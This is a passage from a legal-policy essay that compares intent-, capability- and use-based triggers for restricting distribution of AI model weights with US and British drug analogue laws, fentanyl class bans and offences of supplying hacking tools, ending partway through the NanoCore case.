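# Intent, capability or use: what should make distributing an AI model unlawful

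## What a distribution rule can turn on

An artificial intelligence (AI) model is a program that learned its task from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. What it learned is stored in its weights, the numbers that, together with the model's architecture, make up a working copy. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model, copy it or train it further. Distributing a model means making it available to other people. In the 2020s, the European Union, Britain, the US federal government and several US states wrote rules that affect distribution.

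A distribution rule needs a trigger, a fact that somebody must show before the rule applies. That fact can be the distributor's state of mind, a property of the model, or what other people do with the model. Lawmakers faced the same choice before AI with new drugs, hacking tools and encryption software, and did not settle on one answer.

### How a model reaches other people

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by an international group of experts, describes a range of access levels. At one end, the developer keeps the model private. With hosted access, the model runs on the provider's computers, and users reach it through an app or an API (an interface through which other software sends requests) without holding the weights. Some providers also let customers fine-tune a hosted model, which means training it further to change its skills or behaviour. At the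 other end, the developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download. People often call these models open source, though most of their developers don't release the training code and data.

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can distribute it, as well as the developer, and can alter it before uploading a copy. According to *Can open weight models ever be safe*, by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, the public model-sharing site Hugging Face carries thousands of "uncensored" versions from which people have deliberately removed every safeguard.

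A developer can also distribute the same model in several ways. The Chinese company Moonshot opened hosted access to its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and published the weights eleven days later, as *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) records. A statute that covered only the publishing of weights would not have applied during those eleven days. The EU's AI Act avoids this gap because Recital 97 lists APIs, software libraries, direct downloads and physical copies among the ways of placing a model on the market.

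The routes differ most in what the distributor can do afterwards. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a host can monitor usage, limit the rate of requests, cut off a customer, update the safeguards, investigate abuse and shut the model down, while the developer of an open-weight model loses all of these powers over each downloaded copy. The NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, noted in 2024 that a site such as Hugging Face can take the files down, but people who already have them can pass them on by other means. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still counts taking them down as a significant barrier to casual misusers, though not to motivated ones.

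The largest models need a great deal of hardware, so publishing them does not put them in everybody's hands at once. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) therefore expect misuse of the most capable open-weight models to come mainly from well-resourced groups. But they add, importantly for any law, that one skilled team can strip out the safeguards and upload the result for everyone else. And if the developer learns only after publication that the model is too dangerous, nobody can undo the release, and any remaining measures have to come from the rest of society.

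### Three designs

An intent-based trigger turns on the distributor's purpose, knowledge or apparent purpose. A capability-based trigger turns on what the model can do, as tested or as estimated from a stand-in such as the amount of computation in its training. A use-based trigger turns on who receives the model, what they do with it, or the harm that follows. Suppose a legislature worries about break-ins to computer networks. It might enact any of these invented sentences:

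- Intent-based: "A person commits an offence who distributes an AI model in order that others may use it to gain unauthorised access to computers."
- Capability-based: "No person shall distribute an AI model that can complete, without human help, more than half of the network intrusions listed in the Schedule."
- Use-based: "A person who distributes an AI model is liable for any loss that a recipient causes by using it to gain unauthorised access to a computer."

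To enforce the intent-based sentence, a prosecutor needs evidence about the distributor, such as advertisements, emails or forum posts. The model's skill doesn't matter, so somebody could commit the offence with a model that is very bad at hacking. The capability-based sentence requires evidence about the model, and the distributor's good faith doesn't matter. The use-based sentence requires evidence about what strangers did with the model, which doesn't exist until one of them breaks into a system.

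A use-based rule can apply before any harm occurs if it restricts who may receive a model, for example "No person shall give a listed organisation access to an AI model." A host can try to obey this rule by checking its customers, but someone who posts weights on a public site does not know who downloads them. For open-weight models, a rule about recipients therefore comes close to a ban on publishing.

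The choice between the designs matters much more because models are dual-use, meaning they have both legitimate and harmful uses, often through the same skill. In *Mapping AI Policy*, an introduction to the field for lawmakers, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) give the standard example of a skill that helps an organisation find and patch security holes in its own systems and also helps an attacker find them. They compare a model to an electric motor, whose safety depends on the machine somebody puts it in.

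### The distributor's state of mind

Most serious crimes require a mental element as well as an act. The *Model Penal Code*, a template that the American Law Institute drafted for US state legislatures, ranks mental elements from purpose down to negligence, and New Jersey's criminal code follows it almost word for word. Strict liability, which the Code calls absolute liability, requires no mental element. The last column shows how each test applies to the same case, in which a person publishes a model and a downloader uses it to break into a hospital's network.

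| Mental element | What the prosecution must prove | The person who published the model |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The harm was the person's conscious object | wanted downloaders to break into networks |
| Knowledge | The person was practically certain that the harm would result | did not want break-ins but was as good as sure of them |
| Recklessness | The person consciously disregarded a substantial and unjustifiable risk | saw the danger and published anyway |
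| Negligence | The person should have been aware of such a risk | never thought about it, though a reasonable person would have |
| Strict liability | Nothing about the person's mind | published the model |

Proof of a higher element also satisfies a lower one, so a prosecutor who can show purpose has shown recklessness too. Even recklessness and negligence require a gross deviation from ordinary standards, so a slip is not enough. The risk must be both substantial and unjustifiable, so a court has to weigh the good that the release might do. The Code reserves strict liability for minor violations and for offences in other statutes where the legislature plainly meant to impose it.

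Under the Code's definition of knowledge, a knowledge requirement is easier for the prosecution to prove in a capability-based rule than in a use-based one. A person knows of an existing fact if they are aware of a high probability that it exists, unless they actually believe the contrary. To know of a future result, they must be practically certain that it will happen. A model's capabilities already exist on the day of release, but a stranger's use of the model is a future result. Under a capability-based rule with a knowledge requirement, a developer who strongly suspects that a model is dangerous therefore gains little by declining to test it.

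US courts have had to decide how much a seller must know about customers to be criminally liable. In *Posters 'N' Things, Ltd. v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of an Iowa business that had sold pipes, bongs and "Coke Kits" under a federal statute on drug paraphernalia. The statute did not specify what state of mind a conviction required. The Court declined to require purpose, reasoning that a seller's purpose is to sell and that sellers indifferent to drug use would all escape liability. It required knowledge instead, and held that a seller need only be aware that customers in general were likely to use the goods with drugs.

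That reasoning is hard to apply to a general-purpose model. Most people who buy a bong will use it with drugs, but a company whose model a million people download may be practically certain both that a few of them will misuse it and that the great majority will not. Whether the company "knows" of the misuse then depends on whether the statute requires knowledge about some user or about users in general, a difference drafters can easily overlook.

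A legislature can also use an objective purpose test, which asks what a reasonable person would take the purpose to be, whatever the distributor actually thought. Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* applies one to its offence of making or supplying a generator of fake intimate images. A person supplies a thing for that use if a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think so. In 1994 the US Supreme Court took a similar approach to the phrase "primarily intended" in a drug paraphernalia statute, reading it to refer to an item's likely use. Instructions and the manner of display counted as evidence, so razor blades could be paraphernalia in one shop and not in another. Justice Scalia and two colleagues agreed with the outcome but objected that a seller who does intend drug use ought to fall within the phrase whatever the object looks like. Their objection has some force,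 because an objective test catches a distributor whose disclaimers nobody believes but can miss one who hides a bad purpose behind an innocent-looking page.

The prosecution ordinarily has to prove every element of an offence, but under a reverse burden the defendant must prove a defence. In Britain, a person charged over a generator of fake intimate images can escape conviction by proving that they took all reasonable steps to prevent its use on people who had not consented. Another section of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which had not taken effect by July 2026, covers generators of child sexual abuse images. Under it, a supplier must prove that they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what the generator was. State of mind still matters in that offence, but a supplier who kept no records, or whose thinking the jury finds hard to judge, would be convicted where they would otherwise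 have been acquitted.

### What follows, and when

A trigger determines when a rule applies, but not whether the rule forbids distribution or allows it and imposes duties. The EU's AI Act uses a compute threshold, presuming that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that the provider must then evaluate the model, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattack. Crossing the threshold does not make the release unlawful. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act similarly require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. A company that fails to do so breaks the law, but its distribution of the model remains lawful. A licensing rule falls between the two kinds, since it forbids distribution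 until a regulator approves it.

A ban needs a more accurate trigger than a rule that requires testing and paperwork. The Commission acknowledges that training compute is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do, and uses it because providers can estimate it fairly easily. If that proxy wrongly flags a harmless model, the developer has to do some unnecessary testing and paperwork. Under a ban, the same error would prevent the developer from releasing the model and everyone else from using it.

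Dries Buytaert's *Responsibility follows control* (2026) draws the line in the same place. Buytaert, who founded the web-publishing project Drupal and describes himself as firmly in favor of open weights, thinks governments should block a release only on clear evidence that it would make catastrophic harm much easier than existing tools already do, and that blocking it would reduce the danger instead of moving it to another country. Otherwise, he prefers duties divided according to who controls what. Developers would be responsible for testing, hosting sites for the origin and integrity of files, product builders for what a system is allowed to do, and users for deliberate misuse.

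Timing is a separate choice. A rule can apply before release, as a testing requirement or a licence does, or it can impose liability after harm. Curl and Rozenshtein think that prevention is more valuable when the harm is irreversible, but that it requires predicting the harm and probably forbids too much. Liability lets courts learn from what goes wrong, and the threat of paying damages makes developers careful in advance. But the victims bear the loss first, and a defendant without money can't compensate them and isn't much deterred. Curl and Rozenshtein also doubt that it is fair to blame the maker of an openly shared model for what one user among many does with it.

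Publishing a model's weights strengthens the case for acting early, because a court that finds the release unlawful a year later can punish the distributor but cannot get the copies back. A regulator can test a model before release, and an advertisement may reveal the distributor's purpose on the day of release, but harm can be observed only afterwards. Legislators who want to prevent a release altogether will therefore find it hard to base the rule on harm, even if harm seems a sensible thing to punish.

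### Four releases

The differences between the designs are easiest to see on particular cases. These four are invented.

In Release A, a company publishes the weights of a general-purpose model that scores high on tests of hacking skill. The company does not want anyone to misuse the model. People will download it to write letters, summarise documents and check their own software for flaws, and every copy will include the hacking skill.

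In Release B, someone fine-tunes an image model to make fake nudes of real people and advertises the fine-tuned version for that purpose. The original model had many ordinary uses.

In Release C, a hobbyist downloads an open-weight model, removes its refusals (its trained habit of declining harmful requests) and uploads the copy with the note "for research". The hobbyist has not taught the model any new skills. Researchers do study models with their refusals removed, so the note may be true, but only the hobbyist can be sure.

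In Release D, a laboratory gives only hosted access to its model, and one customer uses the model in an attack. The laboratory had no part in the plan. It still holds the weights and can close the customer's account.

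## Drug analogue laws in the United States and Britain

Drug laws usually work from a list. The US Controlled Substances Act sorts drugs into five schedules, of which Schedule I, which includes heroin and LSD, is the strictest. Adding a drug takes time. According to GAO's *Synthetic Opioids* (2021), a report by Congress's auditors, the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) normally needs the health department to assess the substance first on eight factors, including its pharmacology, history of abuse and danger to public health. In an emergency, the DEA can list a drug based on three of those factors, for at most three years.

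Underground chemists can alter banned drugs faster than governments can ban the new versions. Swapping one group of atoms for another in a banned molecule often leaves the effect much the same, but the new compound is not on the schedules of controlled drugs. In 1985 the Senate Judiciary Committee reported that the police were one step behind the people who did this. Congress responded in 1986 with the Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act, usually called the Analogue Act, which kept the schedules and added a rule for substances that resemble the drugs on them.

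### The limbs of the Analogue Act

The Act defines an analogue in three parts, in section 802(32)(A) of title 21 of the US Code. Under section 813, the law treats an analogue as a Schedule I drug to the extent that it is intended for human consumption.

| Limb | What the prosecution must show | Kind of trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | The molecule is "substantially similar" to that of a Schedule I or II drug | Capability, through a stand-in |
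| Effect | Its stimulant, depressant or hallucinogenic effect is substantially similar to such a drug's, or greater | Capability |
| Claim | The seller represents or intends that it will have such an effect | Intent |
| Consumption | Somebody intends it for human consumption | Intent |

Structure serves as a proxy for effect because a chemist can compare two diagrams without giving either drug to anyone. But structure predicts effect only loosely. GAO notes that benzylfentanyl and thenylfentanyl, both structurally close to the opioid fentanyl, turned out to have no potential for abuse.

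The word "or" stands before the claim limb of the definition, so on an ordinary reading a substance that meets any one of the three limbs is an analogue. Prosecutors argued for this reading in *United States v. Forbes*, a Colorado case. The judge, Babcock (1992), rejected it because alcohol and caffeine would then be analogues based on their effects alone, and powdered sugar would become one as soon as somebody called it cocaine. Babcock also found that the House of Representatives' bill had contained the word "and" after the structure limb, and that Congress had dropped it without explanation.

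Babcock therefore required a similar structure in every case, plus either a similar effect or a claim of one. Other federal courts agreed, and the Second Circuit's 2004 opinion in *United States v. Roberts* cites such decisions from the Third and Eighth Circuits. In 2015 the U.S. Supreme Court assumed this reading was correct without deciding the point, because the government had accepted it for that case.

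On this reading, neither capability nor intent is enough alone. A dealer who passes sugar off as cocaine does not break this Act, and neither does a laboratory supplier who sells a close relative of a banned drug for experiments. But the Act does cover a dealer who promises a cocaine-like high from an inert substance chemically similar to cocaine, because the claim can substitute for the effect.

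### Chemists who could not agree

The substance in *Forbes* was alphaethyltryptamine, or AET. The drug company Upjohn had sold it as an antidepressant from 1960 but withdrew it after some patients suffered toxic side effects. In 1992 anyone could still order it by mail from two chemical manufacturers, and the defendants had allegedly done so. Prosecutors said its structure was substantially similar to those of DMT and DET, two Schedule I hallucinogens.

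Two DEA chemists testified on opposite sides. Frank Sapienza thought AET was similar to the other two molecules because all three are tryptamines with some hallucinogenic and stimulant activity. Roger Ely disagreed because the nitrogen-containing part of AET is a primary amine, while in the other two it is a tertiary amine. Sapienza accepted that reputable scientists disagreed even about how to measure similarity. Two university pharmacologists sided with the defence. An earlier prosecutor had already declined to charge Forbes over AET because the government's own experts were divided, and Forbes had obtained the paperwork.

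Babcock dismissed the case. Constitutional due process requires a criminal law to give fair warning, and these defendants could only have guessed whether AET was an analogue. Babcock added that the definition did not require a seller to know about the similarity, so guilt would depend on a "battle of the experts" at trial.

The ruling covered the Act only as applied to AET, and it did little to help later defendants. An appeals court rejected a challenge that relied on it, in an opinion available on Justia. In *United States v. Klecker* (2002), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia explained that courts judge such challenges on the facts of the case, and that a person whose conduct the statute clearly covers can't complain that it is unclear as applied to others. *Forbes* should probably also be read as a decision on its own facts. Few defendants can show that the government's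 own chemists disagreed and that a prosecutor had already backed down.

In a case that reached the Eleventh Circuit, the defendants argued that the Act was vague as applied to GBL. GBL had no effect on the body in itself, but the body quickly converted it into GHB, a controlled drug. The trial judge refused to dismiss the charges, reasoning that the only reason to swallow GBL was to get the effects of GHB. So a court may have to decide whether to judge a product by what it is when sold or by what it will foreseeably become.

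Courts continued to disagree about how to judge similarity in chemical structure. The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers' *McFadden v. United States* (2015), a brief to the Supreme Court, argued that the federal appeals courts were using several markedly different tests and that scientists had no consensus on the question. Felman, Yanes and Breslow's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2024) asked the Court to consider the Act's wording on similarity, 38 years after Congress wrote it. The U.S. Department of Justice (2021) also criticized the Act, telling Congress that it leaves untrained juries to choose between competing experts and that outcomes had varied from court to court.

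### What the seller must know

Stephen McFadden supplied a video store in Charlottesville, Virginia, with white powders known as "bath salts", under names such as "Speed" and "The New Up". He compared them to cocaine and crystal meth. His labels often said "not for human consumption", or that the product contained none of a list of controlled drugs or their analogues. The trial judge told the jury to convict if McFadden had knowingly distributed a substance with effects like those of a controlled drug and intended people to consume it, and the jury convicted him.

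In *McFadden v. United States* (2015) the Supreme Court held that this was not enough. The Controlled Substances Act punishes a person who "knowingly" distributes a controlled substance, and the Analogue Act extends that offence to analogues, so the prosecution has to prove the same knowledge. It can show that the seller knew the law controlled the substance, even if the seller did not know what the substance was. Or it can show that the seller knew which substance it was and knew the features that make it an analogue, even if the seller had never heard of the Analogue Act. The Court rejected the government's suggestion that it was enough to know that some law regulated the product. It sent the case back for the appeals court to decide whether the faulty jury instruction had made any difference.

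Chief Justice Roberts disagreed with part of this, because he thought that a person who knows only a drug's identity may not know that it is controlled. He gave the example of dextromethorphan and hydrocodone, two cough suppressants that people also take recreationally, of which only hydrocodone is a controlled substance. The majority answered that ignorance of the law is not usually a defence.

The Court also observed that a knowledge requirement makes a vague statute less troubling, which only partly answers Babcock. Sellers can know exactly which molecule they are selling and still not know whether chemists will call it similar to an illegal drug. Prosecutors often rely on circumstantial evidence, such as the seller hiding from the police or knowing that the product gives the same kind of high as an illegal drug.

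Labels like McFadden's were a standard way to avoid the consumption requirement until Congress amended section 813 in 2018. Now the fact that a substance was not marketed for human consumption is not enough, by itself, to show that it was not meant for it. Courts may consider how the seller advertised the product, whether it is any use for its advertised purpose, how its price compares with the normal price of the product it is sold as, and whether the defendant "knew or should have known" that people would swallow, inhale or inject it. On price, for example, the Charlottesville store resold McFadden's powder at $30 to $70 a gram, far more than ordinary bath salts cost. The amendment moves the consumption requirement closer to an objective purpose test, because a jury can infer the purpose from the circumstances, whatever the seller wrote on the packet.

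### Fentanyl and the ban on a whole class

Fentanyl is a licensed painkiller, 50 to 100 times as potent as morphine, and a common cause of fatal overdoses. Between May 2016 and February 2018 the DEA listed 16 newly created relatives of fentanyl one by one. According to the Justice Department, the agency sometimes found another within weeks of listing the last. On 6 February 2018 it issued a temporary order covering every "fentanyl-related substance" not already on a schedule, though it went on listing the most common and harmful ones individually. Congress extended the order several times and made it permanent in July 2025 with the *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* (2025).

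The Act defines the class only by chemical structure. A substance is included if it differs from fentanyl by one or more of five modifications, such as replacing the N-propionyl group, a cluster of atoms, with another group of the same general type. That change alone produces acetyl fentanyl, butyryl fentanyl and furanyl fentanyl. The Attorney General may publish a list of substances that fit the definition, but a compound that fits is illegal even if it isn't on the list.

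Under this definition a chemist only has to identify the molecule. The prosecution no longer needs to prove that the effect resembles fentanyl's, that the structure is "substantially similar", or that the seller meant anyone to consume it. It still has to prove that the seller knew the substance was controlled or knew what it was. The Justice Department argues that listing five modifications gives the public clearer notice than "substantially similar" did, and after *Forbes* that is hard to dispute.

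Evidence that the class ban reduced supply is weaker than its supporters suggest. The department told Congress that police encounters with fentanyl analogues not listed by name had "plummeted" from 7,058 in 2016 and 2017 to 787 in 2018 and 2019. The figures come from GAO, which did not try to establish the cause of the fall. The second figure excludes 5,065 encounters with 11 analogues that the DEA had listed individually shortly before the class order. If the first figure includes encounters with those 11, as the dates suggest, the like-for-like fall is from 7,058 to 5,852, or about 17 percent. The number of new compounds is a better measure of whether the ban worked as intended. It fell from 32 in 2016 to 2018 to 12 between February 2018 and July 2020, but these periods overlap, and China also banned the class in May 2019. Prosecutors brought only eight cases under the class rule up to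 the end of 2020.

The main objection is that the class contains thousands of chemicals whose effects and medical value, according to the Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025), are mostly unknown. Some may be inert, while dangerous opioids with a different structure fall outside the class. Health officials told GAO they were not certain they could ever complete the eight-factor assessment for a class that included compounds nobody had yet made. Without that assessment the DEA could not make the ban permanent by itself, so Congress did it by statute, despite the lack of evidence about capability.

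Part of the harm from such an error falls on defendants. Civil rights groups told GAO that someone could go to prison over a harmless compound, because the prosecution no longer has to prove that the compound has a harmful effect. A letter published by Human Rights Watch (2021) compared the policy to the harsh sentencing laws for crack cocaine and objected to severe mandatory sentences for trace amounts. The government's own 2021 proposal would have exempted the class from quantity-based mandatory minimum sentences, created a quick way to remove harmless compounds, and let courts reduce sentences after a removal. The 2025 Act applies the mandatory minimums and provides no quick way to remove harmless compounds.

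Class-wide bans also hinder research. Ohio State University's *Fentanyl Analogues*, a collection of views on the policy, summarises a 2021 paper which argues that they impede pharmacology and the search for treatments for opioid addiction. The DEA had approved all 28 researchers who applied to study the class, with a median wait of about two months, but some researchers told GAO that collecting every state, university and federal approval could take more than a year. The HALT Fentanyl Act addresses this delay by letting federally funded scientists who already hold a suitable registration start 30 days after notifying the government.

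### Britain's ban by effect

Britain's Psychoactive Substances Act 2016, by contrast, ignores chemical structure and covers any substance that can affect a person's mental functioning or emotional state by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system. Because that definition includes coffee and beer, Parliament exempted alcohol, nicotine, caffeine, food, medicines and drugs that other laws already control, as well as health care and research. The Home Office's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (2018) found no evidence that the Act had harmed any of the exempt trades or activities.

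Under section 5 of the Act, a supplier commits an offence by intentionally supplying a psychoactive substance if they know or suspect, or ought to know or suspect, that it is psychoactive, and know, or are reckless about, whether somebody is likely to consume it for that effect. Something close to negligence is therefore enough regarding what the product can do, but at least recklessness is required regarding what buyers will do with it. The maximum sentence is seven years. The Pharmaceutical Journal points out that the offence applies whatever the substance's potential for harm.

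British prosecutors do not have to compare the drug with a listed one, so trials there avoid the argument that divided the DEA's chemists. Forensic scientists match the sample to a reference substance, and government scientists can testify about laboratory tests of the drug's effect. Defendants in several synthetic cannabis cases argued unsuccessfully that those tests proved too little.

The harder cases concerned nitrous oxide, a gas with medical uses that people also inhale for fun. Some defendants argued that it was exempt as a medicine. In *R v Chapman* (2017) the Court of Appeal held that this depends on the particular product, and that canisters not made for medical purposes and supplied purely for recreation are not medicines. In *R v Rochester* (2018) it confirmed that the gas is psychoactive within the meaning of the Act. After *Chapman*, the same gas could be lawful or unlawful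 depending on why someone made and supplied it, so intent mattered to the exemptions even though the Act starts from capability. In 2023 the government added nitrous oxide to the older list of controlled drugs, which suggests that it found the general ban insufficient.

The Home Office review compared the years before and after the ban but had no comparison group, so it can't prove that the ban caused the changes. The clearest change was in the shops. Six months after the ban, police forces reported that 31 "head shops", which sold drug accessories and legal highs, had closed and 332 retailers had stopped selling the substances. But shops had begun closing before the law took effect, after earlier action by police and local councils. The share of adults under 60 in England and Wales who had used the substances in the past year fell from 0.7 to 0.4 percent, or from about 244,000 people to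 143,000.

Some of the trade moved to the street. Users and drug workers reported that heroin and crack dealers had started selling synthetic cannabinoids too, sometimes near the old head shops. The share of users who had last bought from a stranger rose from 2 to 8 percent, although the survey question changed, so the comparison is rough. In prisons and other secure settings in England, the number of adults in treatment for these drugs rose by a third. Deaths fell in England and Wales but rose significantly in Scotland, where etizolam, a sedative that most victims had taken with opiates, accounted for many of them. The drug-policy charity Transform, in *Psychoactive substances act* (2018), called all this an extensive failure. That seems too strong, since the law ended open sales, but the deaths in Scotland make it hard to call the Act a success.

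The ban did not stop chemists from inventing new drugs either. The Home Office's forensic programme found eight compounds new to Britain in 2016/17, the same number as the year before. Across Europe, the EU's drug monitoring agency recorded 101 new substances in 2014, 98 in 2015, 66 in 2016, 51 in 2017 and 47 in 2024. The Home Office suggests that the supply continues because chemists still gain by avoiding Britain's older drug law, which carries heavier penalties, and because they design for a world market in which other countries still rely on lists of banned drugs.

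### From molecules to models

A list of banned AI models would have the same problem that led Congress to pass the Analogue Act. Anyone who has the weights of a listed model can fine-tune it slightly, rename it and upload a version that is not on the list. If the DEA struggled with 16 new fentanyls in 22 months, a regulator would struggle more with a site that already carries thousands of altered models.

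A class definition would be hard to write for AI models. The five modifications in the HALT Fentanyl Act are useful because chemists have a fair idea of how fentanyl's shape produces its effect. A model's architecture reveals much less about its skills. Developers can train the same architecture into a poor chatbot or a good programmer, and nobody can see the difference in the weights as a chemist could in a diagram. Training compute is the closest thing legislators have to a test of chemical structure. A test of whether one model is "substantially similar" to another would probably lead to worse arguments than those over AET.

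The British approach of banning by effect also needs adjusting for AI models. The British law can cover "any" psychoactive effect because most products have none and the exceptions fit on a short list. Most general-purpose models can write at least some harmful code, so a ban on any such ability would cover nearly all of them. A law on models would have to specify a level of skill, whereas neither drug statute had to set an absolute threshold.

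The biggest difference between drugs and AI models is that a molecule's effect is fixed. Once a laboratory has established what a compound does, the police need only identify a sample of it. A test of a model holds only for the version tested, and people can retrain an open-weight model after its release. GBL is the closest equivalent among drugs because it becomes dangerous only after the body turns it into GHB. But that change is always the same, whereas the result of retraining a model depends on who does it and with what data.

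The evidence of purpose that Congress listed in 2018 applies only partly to AI models. It would work well against somebody who trains a model for one harmful use and sells it under an innocent label, as McFadden did with his powders. But a free general-purpose model has no price that could reveal its purpose, and it is useful for the purposes its developer advertises.

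## Offences of supplying hacking tools

Hacking tools are harder to classify than drugs, which have the same effect whoever sells them. Security staff and criminals often run the same programs, and the difference is whether the owner of the target computer has agreed to it.

Companies hire penetration testers to attack their networks and report the weaknesses they find. Testers and intruders may both begin with nmap, a free program that collects information about computers on a network. Both may also use exploit code, which takes advantage of a software flaw to make a computer do something its owner has not allowed. Defenders run it to check that a flaw is real and that a repair has worked. Remote-access tools, which let someone see and operate a distant computer, are useful to both company help desks and spies.

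Examining a hacking tool's code does not show whether a system's owner has permitted its use. Lawmakers who wanted to punish suppliers as well as intruders therefore had to base the offence on some other fact, and they chose different ones.

| Law | Which tools it covers | The supplier's state of mind | Treatment of legitimate work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budapest Convention, Article 6 | Programs designed or adapted primarily for computer crime | Intends that somebody use the tool for such a crime | Excludes authorised testing and protection |
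| Germany, section 202c | Programs whose purpose is computer crime | Expects a crime and accepts it | Testing with the owner's consent is not a crime to prepare for |
| Britain, section 3A | Any article | Intends criminal use, or believes it likely | No exclusion in the offence itself |
| United States, 18 U.S.C. 2512 | Devices whose design makes them primarily useful for secret interception | Knows this about the design, or has reason to know | Exempts communications providers, police and police contractors |

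### The Budapest compromise

The Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime* (2025 edition), a treaty that European and other states signed in Budapest in 2001, requires its members to criminalise breaking into computers, intercepting private transmissions and damaging data or systems. Article 6 also requires them to criminalise producing, selling, distributing or otherwise making available a program "designed or adapted primarily" for one of those crimes, with the intent that somebody use it to commit one.

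According to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report*, the drafters thought criminals' demand for tools could create a black market, and wanted to act at the source, as a 1929 treaty had done with the means of counterfeiting money. They considered covering only programs designed exclusively for crime, but feared that prosecutors could almost never prove exclusive design. They also considered and rejected covering every program and relying on the supplier's intent alone. As a compromise, they covered programs designed "primarily" for crime, a test they expected to exclude most dual-use tools. They also required direct intent that somebody use the tool for a crime, so that companies making test equipment would not be criminally liable.

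A password is not designed for crime, so Article 6 relies on intent alone for passwords and access codes, unlike for programs. States may opt out of the part about programs, but they must still criminalise the sale and distribution of passwords.

Because the treaty left the meaning of "designed primarily" unclear, German judges had to choose whether it refers to what a program is good at, which would be close to a capability-based trigger, or to what its author intended.

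### Germany: suitability is not enough

Germany implemented Article 6 through section 202c of its Criminal Code, in force since August 2007. The section made it a crime to prepare data espionage or interception by making, selling or distributing a program whose purpose was to commit such an act. The maximum sentence was at first one year in prison. According to the government's notes on the bill, it was enough for crime to be one of the program's objective purposes. Read loosely, that could cover nmap, a network scanner that both administrators and attackers use.

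In *BVerfG 2 BvR 2233/07* (2009), the Federal Constitutional Court declined to hear three people's complaints about section 202c because, on its reading, the section did not apply to anything they had described. One managed a penetration-testing firm that got some of its attack software from anonymous hacker forums. Another, a computer science professor in Berlin, gave students security tools and let anyone download them from his home page. The third used Linux and had nmap installed.

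The court reasoned that a purpose is something a person aims at, so a program does not have a criminal purpose merely because it is suitable, or even especially suitable, for crime. Other sections of the Code, on forging money and identity papers, do rely on suitability, which supported the view that the legislature had meant something narrower here. Convicting on suitability alone would go beyond the wording of the offence, which the German constitution forbids in criminal law. The court therefore looked to the intention of whoever developed or modified the program. That intention had to show outwardly, for example in the program itself or in sales and advertising clearly aimed at illegal use.

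The testing firm's forum software could well meet that test. But the firm's clients had agreed to the attacks, so its staff were not preparing a crime.

The professor's case was harder, because he assumed that a small share of his students misused the tools and had been told of cases. German scholars mostly agree that section 202c requires less than the direct intent required by the treaty, and that a supplier need only expect a crime and accept it. A prosecutor could have argued that the professor did. The court never reached that question, because the offence also requires a program written for crime, and nothing suggested that anyone had written his tools for that purpose.

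### Britain: believing that misuse is likely

Section 3A of Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 covers "any article", which includes any program or data in electronic form. A person commits an offence by making, adapting or supplying an article with the intention that it be used in a computer crime. It is also an offence to supply one "believing that it is likely" to be used that way, even if the supplier hopes it won't be.

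The Act does not define "likely". As with a knowledge requirement, the result can depend on whether the supplier's belief must be about at least one user or about users in general. The Berlin professor would have had to argue that point under British law.

The Crown Prosecution Service, which prosecutes most crime in England and Wales, has tried to narrow the offence through guidance, which does not bind the courts. It tells prosecutors to consider whether the developer made the article solely for computer crime, whether it is sold through legitimate channels, and how widely people install it and use it lawfully. These questions bring back much of what Parliament left out of the offence. They favour established products over a tool that a researcher posted last week, which has no sales channel or installed base.

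### Wiretapping devices in the United States

An older American law, 18 U.S.C. 2512, relies on a device's design. It criminalises shipping a device while "knowing or having reason to know" that its design makes it "primarily useful" for secretly intercepting communications (govinfo, *Manufacture, distribution, possession, and advertising of wire, oral, or electronic communication intercepting*). "Having reason to know" is close to negligence.

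Congress kept the class of banned devices small. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Scope of 18 U.S.C § 2512 Prohibitions*, legislators had in mind devices such as a transmitter inside a martini olive or a microphone disguised as a cuff link. They exempted the directional microphones that broadcasters use at sports events. The *Schweihs* decision, as OpenJurist's *United States v. Herring* summarises it, limited the ban to devices with few if any lawful uses. It added that a device built specifically for covert eavesdropping was still legal if its design did not make it primarily useful for that purpose. The German court gave the developer's aim far more weight.

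It is a separate offence to advertise any device, even an ordinary tape recorder, for use in secret interception. The maximum sentence for either offence is five years. In 2014 prosecutors charged the seller of StealthGenie, a phone app for secretly monitoring someone else's calls and messages, with both offences. He pleaded guilty and was fined $500,000.

### NanoCore

U.S. federal law has no general offence of supplying a hacking program, so prosecutors usually charge sellers as their customers' accomplices or co-conspirators. According to a plea agreement from another computer case, published by the Department of Justice, an accomplice must have helped intentionally and must have acted before the crime was complete "with the knowledge and intention of helping" someone commit it.

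Taylor Huddleston, a young programmer in Arkansas, began writing a remote-access tool called NanoCore in late 2012. The Daily Beast's *FBI Arrests Hacker Who Hacked No One* describes it largely from his account. NanoCore let a buyer watch another computer's screen, open its files, record its keystrokes, download stored passwords and turn on its webcam. Commercial products offered some of the same functions. Huddleston charged $25 and said he had hoped to sell to school administrators, support firms and worried parents. But he launched it on HackForums, a site where beginners swap advice on breaking into computers, because people there knew him.

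In public he behaved like an honest seller. He wrote that NanoCore "does not permit illegal use" and told buyers he didn't want to see words like "slave" and "infect". He used Net Seal, a licensing system he had also written, to disable the copies of customers who appeared to be hacking. He made NanoCore's control panel display the buyer's licence number so he could identify people who posted hacking tutorials on YouTube. He eventually removed the password and keystroke functions, and users complained that he had taken out the main features. Others cracked the licensing and shared free copies, and security companies saw attacks jump with each new cracked version.

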